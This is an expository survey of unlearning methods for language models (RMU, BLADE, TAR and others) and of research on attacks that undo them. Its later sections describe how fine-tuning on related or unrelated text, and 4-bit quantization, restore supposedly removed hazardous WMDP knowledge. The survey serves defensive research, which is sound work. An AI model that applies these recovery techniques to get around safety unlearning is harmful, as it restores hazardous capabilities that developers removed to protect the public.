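Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes for the tokens it receives, rather than the probabilities of answers. Later layers use these activations, so scrambling them for one subject should prevent the model from producing useful answers about it.

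An engineer first chooses a layer and draws a random direction u, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 scaled to length 1. The direction stays fixed during training. A coefficient c sets how far along it the target lies. For text in the forget set, training pushes the layer's activations h towards that target:

forget loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − c u‖²

For text in the retain set, training holds the activations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model, h₀:

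retain loss = average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the method's total loss as the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If the activation for "Skerrow" is (1, 2), the squared distance is 25 + 36 = 61. As the activation nears (6, 8), the loss and its gradient both shrink to zero. RMU's forget loss therefore has a lower bound, like NPO's, but it also reaches that bound at a definite point, where its gradient no longer changes the model.

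RMU updates only a few layers, which saves memory during training. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, it updated layers 5, 6 and 7, while NPO and SimNPO updated the whole model. They consider this the reason RMU preserved more general knowledge than the other two methods. Li and colleagues also saved memory this way with a model of 34 billion weights.

Their first version, CUT, subtracted the activations for the prompt "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, and pushed the activations for the forget text along the difference. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only to 57.0%. RMU replaced these directions with a random one. Judging by Fan and colleagues' RMU scores, the random direction did about as well, although the two sets of figures come from different experiments.

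To check whether CUT had only hidden the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on half of the questions to pick out correct answers from the model's activations, then tested it on the other half. The classifier did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is evidence that the knowledge did not survive in a simple, readable form, but it may survive in a form that more training could restore.

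### What RMU depends on

The choices of layer and c are linked. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that c determines the size of the shift, and a shift that is large relative to small activations may barely change large ones. Adaptive RMU addresses this by making the target's length proportional to the size of each forget example's original activation.

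Toufikuzzaman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this sensitivity. They used layer 7 and a coefficient of 2 for both the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. After the models were trained to forget two authors, the average probability of the answers they were meant to forget was 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.86 in the larger one. The same settings worked moderately well in the smaller model but nearly failed in the larger one, though the models also differ in other ways.

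The choice of training texts matters as much to RMU as the choice of layer. RMU has no list of facts to remove, so the forget and retain sets alone define the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because their biology and computing sets were similar enough to the forget set for training on them to restore some of what the model was unlearning.

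MMLU scores for college-level biology and computer science held up, but scores for virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders need, fell sharply. The general Wikipedia text used to preserve other knowledge gave no signal that introductory virology should be kept. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

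*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the random perturbation itself, which does not account for features that hazardous and harmless text share. One test by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues is consistent with this criticism. It used KnowUndo, a benchmark whose privacy task has closely related forget and retain sets. RMU reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the answers to be forgotten from 0.67 to 0.07, but it also reduced the overlap with the answers to be retained from 0.70 to 0.08.

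*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that nobody can tell from the changed weights what RMU has altered, so engineers can find out only by testing.

### Retention as a limit

NPO, SimNPO and RMU all still add a forget loss to a weighted retain loss, and *LEAF-OPD* (November 2026) gives this sum as the general formula. The weight is hard to choose because a value such as λ = 2 doesn't indicate how much knowledge the model will lose, and a value that suits the start of training may be wrong by the end.

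*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) states the problem differently:

minimize the forget loss, subject to retain loss ≤ ε

The engineer specifies the acceptable damage, ε, and the training procedure, called PDU, adjusts the weight to respect it.

*GUARD* (2025) works out what such a limit implies for a single small step. Let g be the direction that raises the prediction loss on the forget set fastest, and k the same for the retain set. If the retain loss may not rise at all, the best step is g with its component along k removed:

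step ∝ g − [(g·k) / (k·k)] k

With g = (2, 1) and k = (1, 0), the step is (0, 1). It raises the loss on the forget set at half the rate of a step along (1, 0) and, to a first approximation, leaves the retain loss unchanged. With g = (2, 0), the step is zero and the model cannot forget without some damage, so a limit makes the conflict between the two goals explicit but does not remove it.

*BLUR* (2025) splits the problem into two levels, with forgetting at the lower and retention at the upper. BLADE reverses the levels. It repairs the model with three quick training steps on retained text, then takes one slower step that combines forgetting with the limit. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reason that forgetting damages the model, so it should not run for several steps unchecked.

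If v is the amount by which the retain loss exceeds ε, the slower step minimizes

forget loss + λv + (ρ/2) max(0, v)²

and λ then changes according to the result. With their setting of ρ = 0.1, a retain loss 0.5 above the limit raises λ by 0.05, while one 0.5 below it lowers λ by only 0.005. Protection therefore tightens quickly and relaxes slowly. PDU adjusts its weight at the same rate in both directions, and in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' runs its retain loss kept oscillating.

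BLADE's forget loss is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. For each token in the forget set, the loss is

max(0, 0.7 log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and V the size of the vocabulary. For Llama 2, with V = 32,000, the loss reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,400 tokens. Beyond that point the gradient is exactly zero, whereas NPO's only becomes small.

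All the changes go into LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. The adapters are about 0.2% of the size of a 7-billion-weight model. Disabling them restores the original model, so a mistake is easy to undo, but the frozen weights still contain everything that unlearning was meant to remove.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score between 0 and 1. On MUSE's books, BLADE scored 0.82, SimNPO 0.75 and PDU 0.60. On the news articles, PDU scored 0.58 and BLADE 0.54. But PDU's score fell to 0.005 when the news forget set was four times as large, and to 0.02 after two successive unlearning requests. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in all of the news tests. The comparison with PDU is fairer than the one with SimNPO, because PDU, like BLADE, had settings chosen for each benchmark.

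In trials on the books, removing the limit cut BLADE's score from 0.82 to 0.23. Removing the repair steps hardly changed the score, but replacing the entropy loss with NPO's reduced it to 0.01 because the model still reproduced almost word for word the text it was supposed to forget. The gain evidently comes from combining the limit with a forget loss that switches itself off, although these trials used a single random seed.

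BLADE sets its limit on the retain loss, ε, at a multiple of the model's initial retain loss, using 0.85 on TOFU and 3.2 on MUSE. The MUSE limit is loose, since it lets the loss more than triple. On the books data, BLADE took longer than NPO (112 minutes against 94) but needed only 19 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 79.

BLADE is not designed to imitate a retrained model. Its answers about forgotten material are sometimes strings of meaningless tokens, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue are less misleading than plausible false answers. Such answers do well on their metric. On TOFU's smallest request, BLADE scored 0.81 and the retrained model 0.66, because the retrained model's answers still match some of the forgotten wording. The limit did not make forgetting permanent. One pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten TOFU data cut BLADE's score by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%.

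## Fine-tuning and compression bring the knowledge back (2024–2026)

One pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten TOFU data undid most of BLADE's unlearning, but that data contained the answers, so the model may have learned them again. A stricter test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on material that does not contain the facts being tested, and then ask about them. If the model can now answer, and the answers could not be inferred from the new material, the weights still held them.

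For example, an engineer could make a model forget Orla Venn and several other organ repairers, fine-tune it on the other repairers' home towns, and then ask where Venn grew up. The other towns give no clue to hers, so a model that had lost the fact could only guess. If the model had merely stopped stating the fact, it might correctly answer "Skerrow".

### Related text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the forgotten material. Anyone who can download a model's weights could do the same, as could customers of companies that offer fine-tuning as a service.

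Hu and colleagues used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger" in it. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the small Phi-1.5 model forget ten TOFU authors, then recovered book titles by training it on questions that never mentioned those titles. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

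For hazardous knowledge, they started from 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write general background from these articles. They checked that this text did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 then graded the models' free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Zephyr-7B, after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, unlearned | Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning |
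|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.92 | – | 3.69 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Ascent with cross-entropy on the retain set | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| Ascent with KL divergence on the retain set | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

These scores may overstate how much knowledge came back. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing broken text, so training on any fluent prose could raise its score. Three of the fine-tuned Zephyr models scored higher than the original.

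Hu and colleagues' test on copyrighted text does not have this weakness. They had a Llama 2 7B chat model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and fine-tuned the model on generated facts about the main characters. They then gave it the first halves of 15 passages of 80 words and compared its continuations with the real ones. The overlap was 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut it to 0.19 and NPO to 0.03, but fine-tuning raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.72. The model could not have got the novel's wording from general facts about the characters or from fluency alone.

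An artificial example suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorize lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" several times, and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of the pair is a product:

p(Anthony, Mark) = p(Anthony) × p(Mark | Anthony)

Unlearning had lowered both factors. Fine-tuning raised the first directly, and the second rose with it, although the training text no longer contained "Mark". The association between the two names had survived, and its strength greatly affected how often the model produced the pair. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

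The fine-tuning text also affected how often the pair returned. Fine-tuning on English lists ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, compared with 20% of the time for lists of English women's names and 9% for gibberish.

### Independent facts

Related text leaves some doubt about what a model could have inferred from it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to exclude such inference. They start from a definition. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and Y the answer to a question, treated as if it could have been different. Unlearning has removed the answer if

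I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, the resulting weights would not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that had learned 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five, they fine-tune the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. The result is a recovery rate:

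recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Three of Deeb and Roger's data sets covered facts from Llama 3 8B's pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed overlapping ones. They applied unlearning to the facts written as plain sentences, but fine-tuned and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

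The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three data sets. This figure can overstate how much knowledge returned, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. That would restore about 80% of the original's lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the event dates after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%. The facts therefore cannot have survived mainly because unlearning had to protect other knowledge.

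Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability. They questioned whether unlearning had any advantage over ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

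### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Results differed on Deeb and Roger's fourth data set, which paired randomly generated names with random years of birth that they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after either gradient ascent with a retain term or training on wrong answers.

As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above guessing. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 30%. Two of the three methods had evidently removed most of the information or made it unrecoverable by this attack.

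To check whether the attack could find hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained them. They taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on the other groups raised it to 83%. The attack can therefore expose hidden facts, even those learned through fine-tuning. It could still miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden in separate parts of the network.

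Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can reverse. A fact learned in the main training run may be tied to much more of the network. However, they tested only one fine-tuned data set, and its first version contained some names twice with different birthdays. The attack seemed to recover the facts in that version, but most of the recovery disappeared after a reviewer asked about duplicates and Deeb and Roger replaced them.

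This difference affects benchmarks. TOFU and MUSE both add their target facts by fine-tuning, so unlearning methods may look more durable on them than they would on facts from the main training run. But Hu and colleagues did recover fine-tuned material, including passages from a novel. One likely reason is that they recovered it by fine-tuning on related text, whereas one person's birthday has no connection with another's. The wording of the forget set may also have affected the results. Deeb and Roger used several GPT-4o rephrasings of each fact for unlearning, and later work found that such variety makes forgetting last longer.

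### Shared sentence structure

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* by Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) questions whether text restores forgotten knowledge because its topic is related. A benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), which shares the name BLUR with the separate two-level method, had found that text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of it. But its data sets differed in size, so a single pass over a larger one meant more updates. Recovery could also peak partway through training. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every data set for the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, placeholder Latin restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

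They then separated topic from sentence structure. Llama 2 7B forgot ten TOFU authors, and the target was the answer to questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

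similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

Two sentences of 40 characters that differ by ten edits score 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other set.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though those questions could contain the forgotten names. Fine-tuning on questions that asked for different authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few updates. The pattern was the same for NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but the second kind of fine-tuning could bring all of them back.

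Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name that follows. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the keywords, so much of the forgetting consisted of making the template unlikely.

The same could happen with Orla Venn. Suppose ascent cuts the probability of "grew up in" after Venn's name to one in a million, but leaves "Skerrow" with a probability of 0.4 after that phrase. The model will almost never state the town. Fine-tuning on "Tom Reed grew up in Leeds" makes the phrase likely again, so the model can once more complete it with "Skerrow".

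Their remedy adds a preparation step in which GPT-4o paraphrases the questions in the forget set so that they no longer share a template, and a filter removes unsuitable versions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on this forget set, fine-tuning on the name questions restored nothing. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which reduced the damage. The average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original wording. That is still a poor score, and the attack used the old template, which the paraphrasing was designed to break up. An attacker who trained on a wider range of sentence patterns might do better.

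### Changes in the dominant components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

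Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of this movement fine-tuning reversed:

recovery ratio = movement back during fine-tuning / movement away during unlearning

The ratio was often above 90% for the dominant components and much lower for the minor ones. In a simplified model of training, they derived

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t)

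where σ² is the variance along a component, t the number of fine-tuning steps and c a positive constant. If cσ²t is 3 for a dominant component, fine-tuning reverses about 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3% in the same number of steps. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set.

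This explanation is compatible with the one based on sentence structure, because dominant components reflect what many examples share, which can include a stock phrase. Neither team tested whether the two explanations describe the same effect.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor components. Engineers must first collect activations over the whole forget set, compute the components and choose how many to subtract.

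They tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's attack, using RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain network blocks towards right angles to the original outputs. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
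|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Adding MCU to plain RMU made almost no difference here, though on the event dates it lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 64.3% to 54.9%. Adding it to CIR had a clearer benefit. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that MCU reduced the rise in accuracy caused by fine-tuning from 17.0 points to 5.7. Part of that improvement is because the version without MCU started below chance, so it is fairer to compare the final scores, which were 37.2% without MCU and 31.6% with it.

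A control supports this explanation. Subtracting the same number of random directions or mid-ranked components left accuracy after fine-tuning at about 37%, so the benefit depended specifically on avoiding the dominant components.

### Different methods resist different training

Someone may fine-tune an unlearned model to restore the removed knowledge, or a company may do it only to adapt the model to a task such as solving maths problems. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve unlearning methods in both situations on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They unlearned WMDP's biology material, then fine-tuned the models either on samples from the forget set or on unrelated tasks: maths problems, judging the sentiment of sentences, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

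Training on the forget set restored more knowledge. Among methods without special protection, NPO, SimNPO and gradient ascent with a retain term resisted this training better than RMU and similar methods that scramble activations. The order could reverse under unrelated training, where RMU, for instance, held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. A developer who expects customers to adapt a model to harmless tasks might therefore choose a different method from one who fears a deliberate attack.

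This ranking is relative, and RMU can still fail under unrelated training. Łucki and colleagues undid most of its effect with only ten unrelated examples. The result also depends on the kind of question. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences.

NPO's resistance may also come partly from damage to the model, since a model that has trouble writing answers will also reveal less of what it knows. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse when the model had to follow instructions or write out solutions to maths problems.

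### Forgetting that disappears in rounding

Quantization tests for hidden knowledge more directly than fine-tuning because it involves no training on new facts. Developers usually train and unlearn with 16 bits per weight, then often quantize the finished model to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that introduced NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this step can undo unlearning.

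"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" tested gradient ascent and NPO on the news and books in the MUSE benchmark. When the methods included a retain term, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

These percentages compare each unlearned model with the original model at the same precision. For example, after gradient ascent with KL divergence on the retain set, the model scored 13.0 for reciting the Harry Potter novels, which is 13% of the original model's 99.8. Compressing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6, which is 89% of the original model's 85.3 at 4 bits.

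The retrained model, which serves as a control, scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 after, so compressing a model to 4 bits does not itself add knowledge of a text. Two other compression methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did.

The explanation lies in the size of the updates. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid:

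stored weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, Δ is the distance between grid points, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.309, both values round to 0.3, and the change is lost. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625, and the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.30625, so the change is kept.

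A tiny change can also push a weight across the boundary between two grid points if the weight is already close to it. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.003 on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 will move about 3% of them to a new value. The other 97% round to the same value as before unlearning.

Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly because engineers want to protect the rest of the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about a thirtieth of the rate originally used to train Llama 3 8B, and the retain term also keeps the weights near their original values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts typical changes in Llama 3.1 8B at around 10⁻⁶ per weight, while the values in a common 4-bit format are about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. At that ratio, unlearning would change the stored 4-bit value of only about one weight in 840.

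### Larger updates and their cost

An obvious way to keep small updates from disappearing is to make them larger. *Forgetting That Sticks* sets a minimum size for each change so that it is certain to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which raises the learning rate to between 5 and 20 times MUSE's. Updates of that size would do a lot of damage across the whole model, so SURE adds a weight mask that limits them to selected modules, such as attention heads, instead of selecting single weights. Depending on the setting, 1% to 10% of modules may change.

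SURE sharply reduced the 4-bit model's recitation of the novels. The recitation score fell from 66.0 to zero with NPO and cross-entropy on the retain set, and from 75.6 to 16.4 with gradient ascent and KL divergence. SURE was less effective at removing knowledge of the plots and characters. With NPO and KL divergence, the 4-bit model's score for that knowledge rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9.

The larger updates also weakened knowledge and abilities the models were meant to keep. In the 4-bit model trained with ascent and KL divergence, knowledge of the retained fan-wiki pages fell from 51.3 to 35.5. With ascent and cross-entropy, the score on one truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression, and a general trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high learning rate can bias the model towards the retain set at the expense of everything else.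 They also found the method very sensitive to its settings, and their search over 45 combinations of learning rate, retain weight and threshold adds to the preparation.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tried to build the rounding into training. Their objective adds a second forget loss, calculated on a copy of the model with weights rounded to 4 bits:

−L_forget(θ) − α L_forget(rounded θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

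Minimizing this raises the prediction loss on the forget set both before and after rounding. On TOFU, with α at 1.5 or more, accuracy on the forgotten authors stayed below 5% before and after rounding, but only because the model had forgotten nearly everything. Accuracy on the retained authors was also below 5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent. At α = 1, accuracy was 32% on the retained authors but still 27.5% on the forgotten ones before rounding.

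### Adapters and conflicting results

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which BLADE also uses, offer another way to make larger changes. The update to each frozen weight matrix W is a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A:

new W = W + (α/r) BA

The number r sets how thin the matrices are, and α scales the update. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that this restriction protects the rest of the model and so allows learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more. They merged the adapters into Llama 2 7B before rounding, so that compression acted on the final weights.

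Adapters mainly improved what the compressed models retained. With NPO and cross-entropy on MUSE's books, they raised the 4-bit model's knowledge of the fan-wiki pages from 50.2 to 58.1. Their effect on forgetting was mixed. In the same comparison, recitation of the novels fell from 41.2 to 20.3, but knowledge of their contents rose from 25.6 to 36.6. On the news articles, recitation also rose, from 23.9 to 37.8.

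Abitante and colleagues present their results for models without adapters as evidence that ordinary unlearning fails under compression, but these models' scores do not show the jump in memorization that Zhang and colleagues reported. The next table compares the two studies' scores for reciting the Harry Potter novels.

| Model | Zhang and colleagues, full precision | Zhang and colleagues, 4 bits | Abitante and colleagues, full precision | Abitante and colleagues, 4 bits |
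|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Ascent with cross-entropy | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent with KL divergence | 13.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.4 | 66.0 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| NPO with KL divergence | 12.4 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.7 |

In the newer NPO runs, unlearning had left much of the text in place, so compression had less to restore. That cannot explain the ascent runs, where the models recited nothing at either precision. Abitante and colleagues searched for their own retain weights between 0.1 and 300, and their runs may have changed the models' parameters more. These results show that 4-bit storage does not always undo unlearning, even with the same methods and books.

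How much quantization restores also depends on the type of knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that it restored less on WMDP than on MUSE. At 4 bits, models unlearned with RMU and similar methods lost some accuracy on the hazardous questions and much more on general knowledge, while those unlearned with NPO and related methods hardly changed. Fan and colleagues warn that a compressed model may seem to have forgotten more simply because it has become less capable.

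Khan and Sohel reported that rounding to 4 bits brought back forgotten knowledge in a different setup, where the base model is already compressed and the adapters stay separate at 16 bits. They simulated rounding the adapters of Llama 3 8B Instruct to 4 bits. This raised accuracy on forgotten TOFU authors from 2.8% to 26.2% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% in the one unlearned with ascent plus a retain term. The knowledge did not return when they merged the adapters and applied a real 4-bit format to the whole model.

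They also conclude that 8-bit storage is harmless, because every method scored zero accuracy on the forgotten authors at 8 bits. But this includes methods that had not made the model forget before compression. NPO scored 63.6% at full precision, zero at 8 bits and 61.3% at 4 bits, which suggests a fault in the 8-bit simulation rather than successful forgetting. With real 8-bit compression of merged models, Khan and Sohel saw recovery of 57% and 65%, relative to the scores before compression, for the two ascent methods. The MUSE experiments are better evidence that 8 bits is usually safe, since Zhang and colleagues and Abitante and colleagues both found that 8-bit models behaved much like the uncompressed ones.

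Fine-tuning may undo an unlearning update even if rounding does not. Hu and colleagues also used adapters to unlearn hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning on their background text raised the average grade from 1.67 to 5.20 after gradient ascent and from 1.00 to 5.08 after NPO. They consider unlearning through adapters easier to undo than unlearning through full fine-tuning, although the final grade after gradient ascent was higher with full fine-tuning, at 6.20. In Khan and Sohel's experiments, 50 steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten authors to 43.6%, compared with 26.2% after rounding.

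## Training the forgetting to last (2024–2026)

Standard unlearning computes the forget loss only at the model's current weights, so it does not guard against later changes to them. Several teams treat this as an optimization flaw that better training can correct. Some simulate weight changes during unlearning, while others look for weights at which such changes have little effect.

### An attack inside every training step

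Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the attacks directly. They designed their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), for models whose weights anyone can download. They assume an attacker who can fine-tune for about 500 steps but cannot spend a significant fraction of the model's training cost.

TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning method. For hazardous knowledge they used one that resembles RMU, except that each token in the forget set has its own random target direction. The second stage is a training loop with another training run inside it. At each step of the outer loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At several points along the way it calculates a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the copy still cannot predict hazardous text. It then discards the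 copy and updates the original weights θ to minimize

λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks. An exact gradient would have to trace how each starting weight affects all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ and applies the gradients from the shifted weights to the original ones.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. When the outer loop raised the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Maximizing the entropy of the copy's predictions eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps. In one longer test, the loss stayed above 7 per token for 1,000 steps; a loss of 7 means giving the right token a probability of about one in 1,100.

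TAR takes a lot of computation. Over 750 outer steps, it runs 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning and also computes gradients for the outer loop. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB GPUs for Llama 3 8B. Shorter simulated attacks would take less computation, but when the team varied the length from 8 to 64 steps, longer attacks gave longer-lasting protection.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column averages 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

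| WMDP subject | Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous questions before attack | Hazardous questions after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
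| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology test, a weaker setting, with λ₁ at 1 instead of 4, kept MMLU at 62.5%, but accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

### What the re-tests found

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. After the first release, a re-test by Qi and colleagues exposed two problems, which Tamirisa and colleagues describe in an appendix. The first was a weakness to certain inputs that could be exploited without changing the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues traced it to their retain set, a collection of instructions and answers that included much material from the hazardous subjects. When they cleaned the data and trained new models, the weakness disappeared.

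The other problem, Qi and colleagues found, was that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. A software library had replaced the TAR team's random seeds with a default, so their test attacks had used only orders already used in the model's training. With the fault fixed, the protection held for 500 steps under several orders and became erratic after that. Shuffling should make little difference to a model that no longer holds the knowledge, so this result suggests that TAR had obstructed the attack without removing the knowledge.

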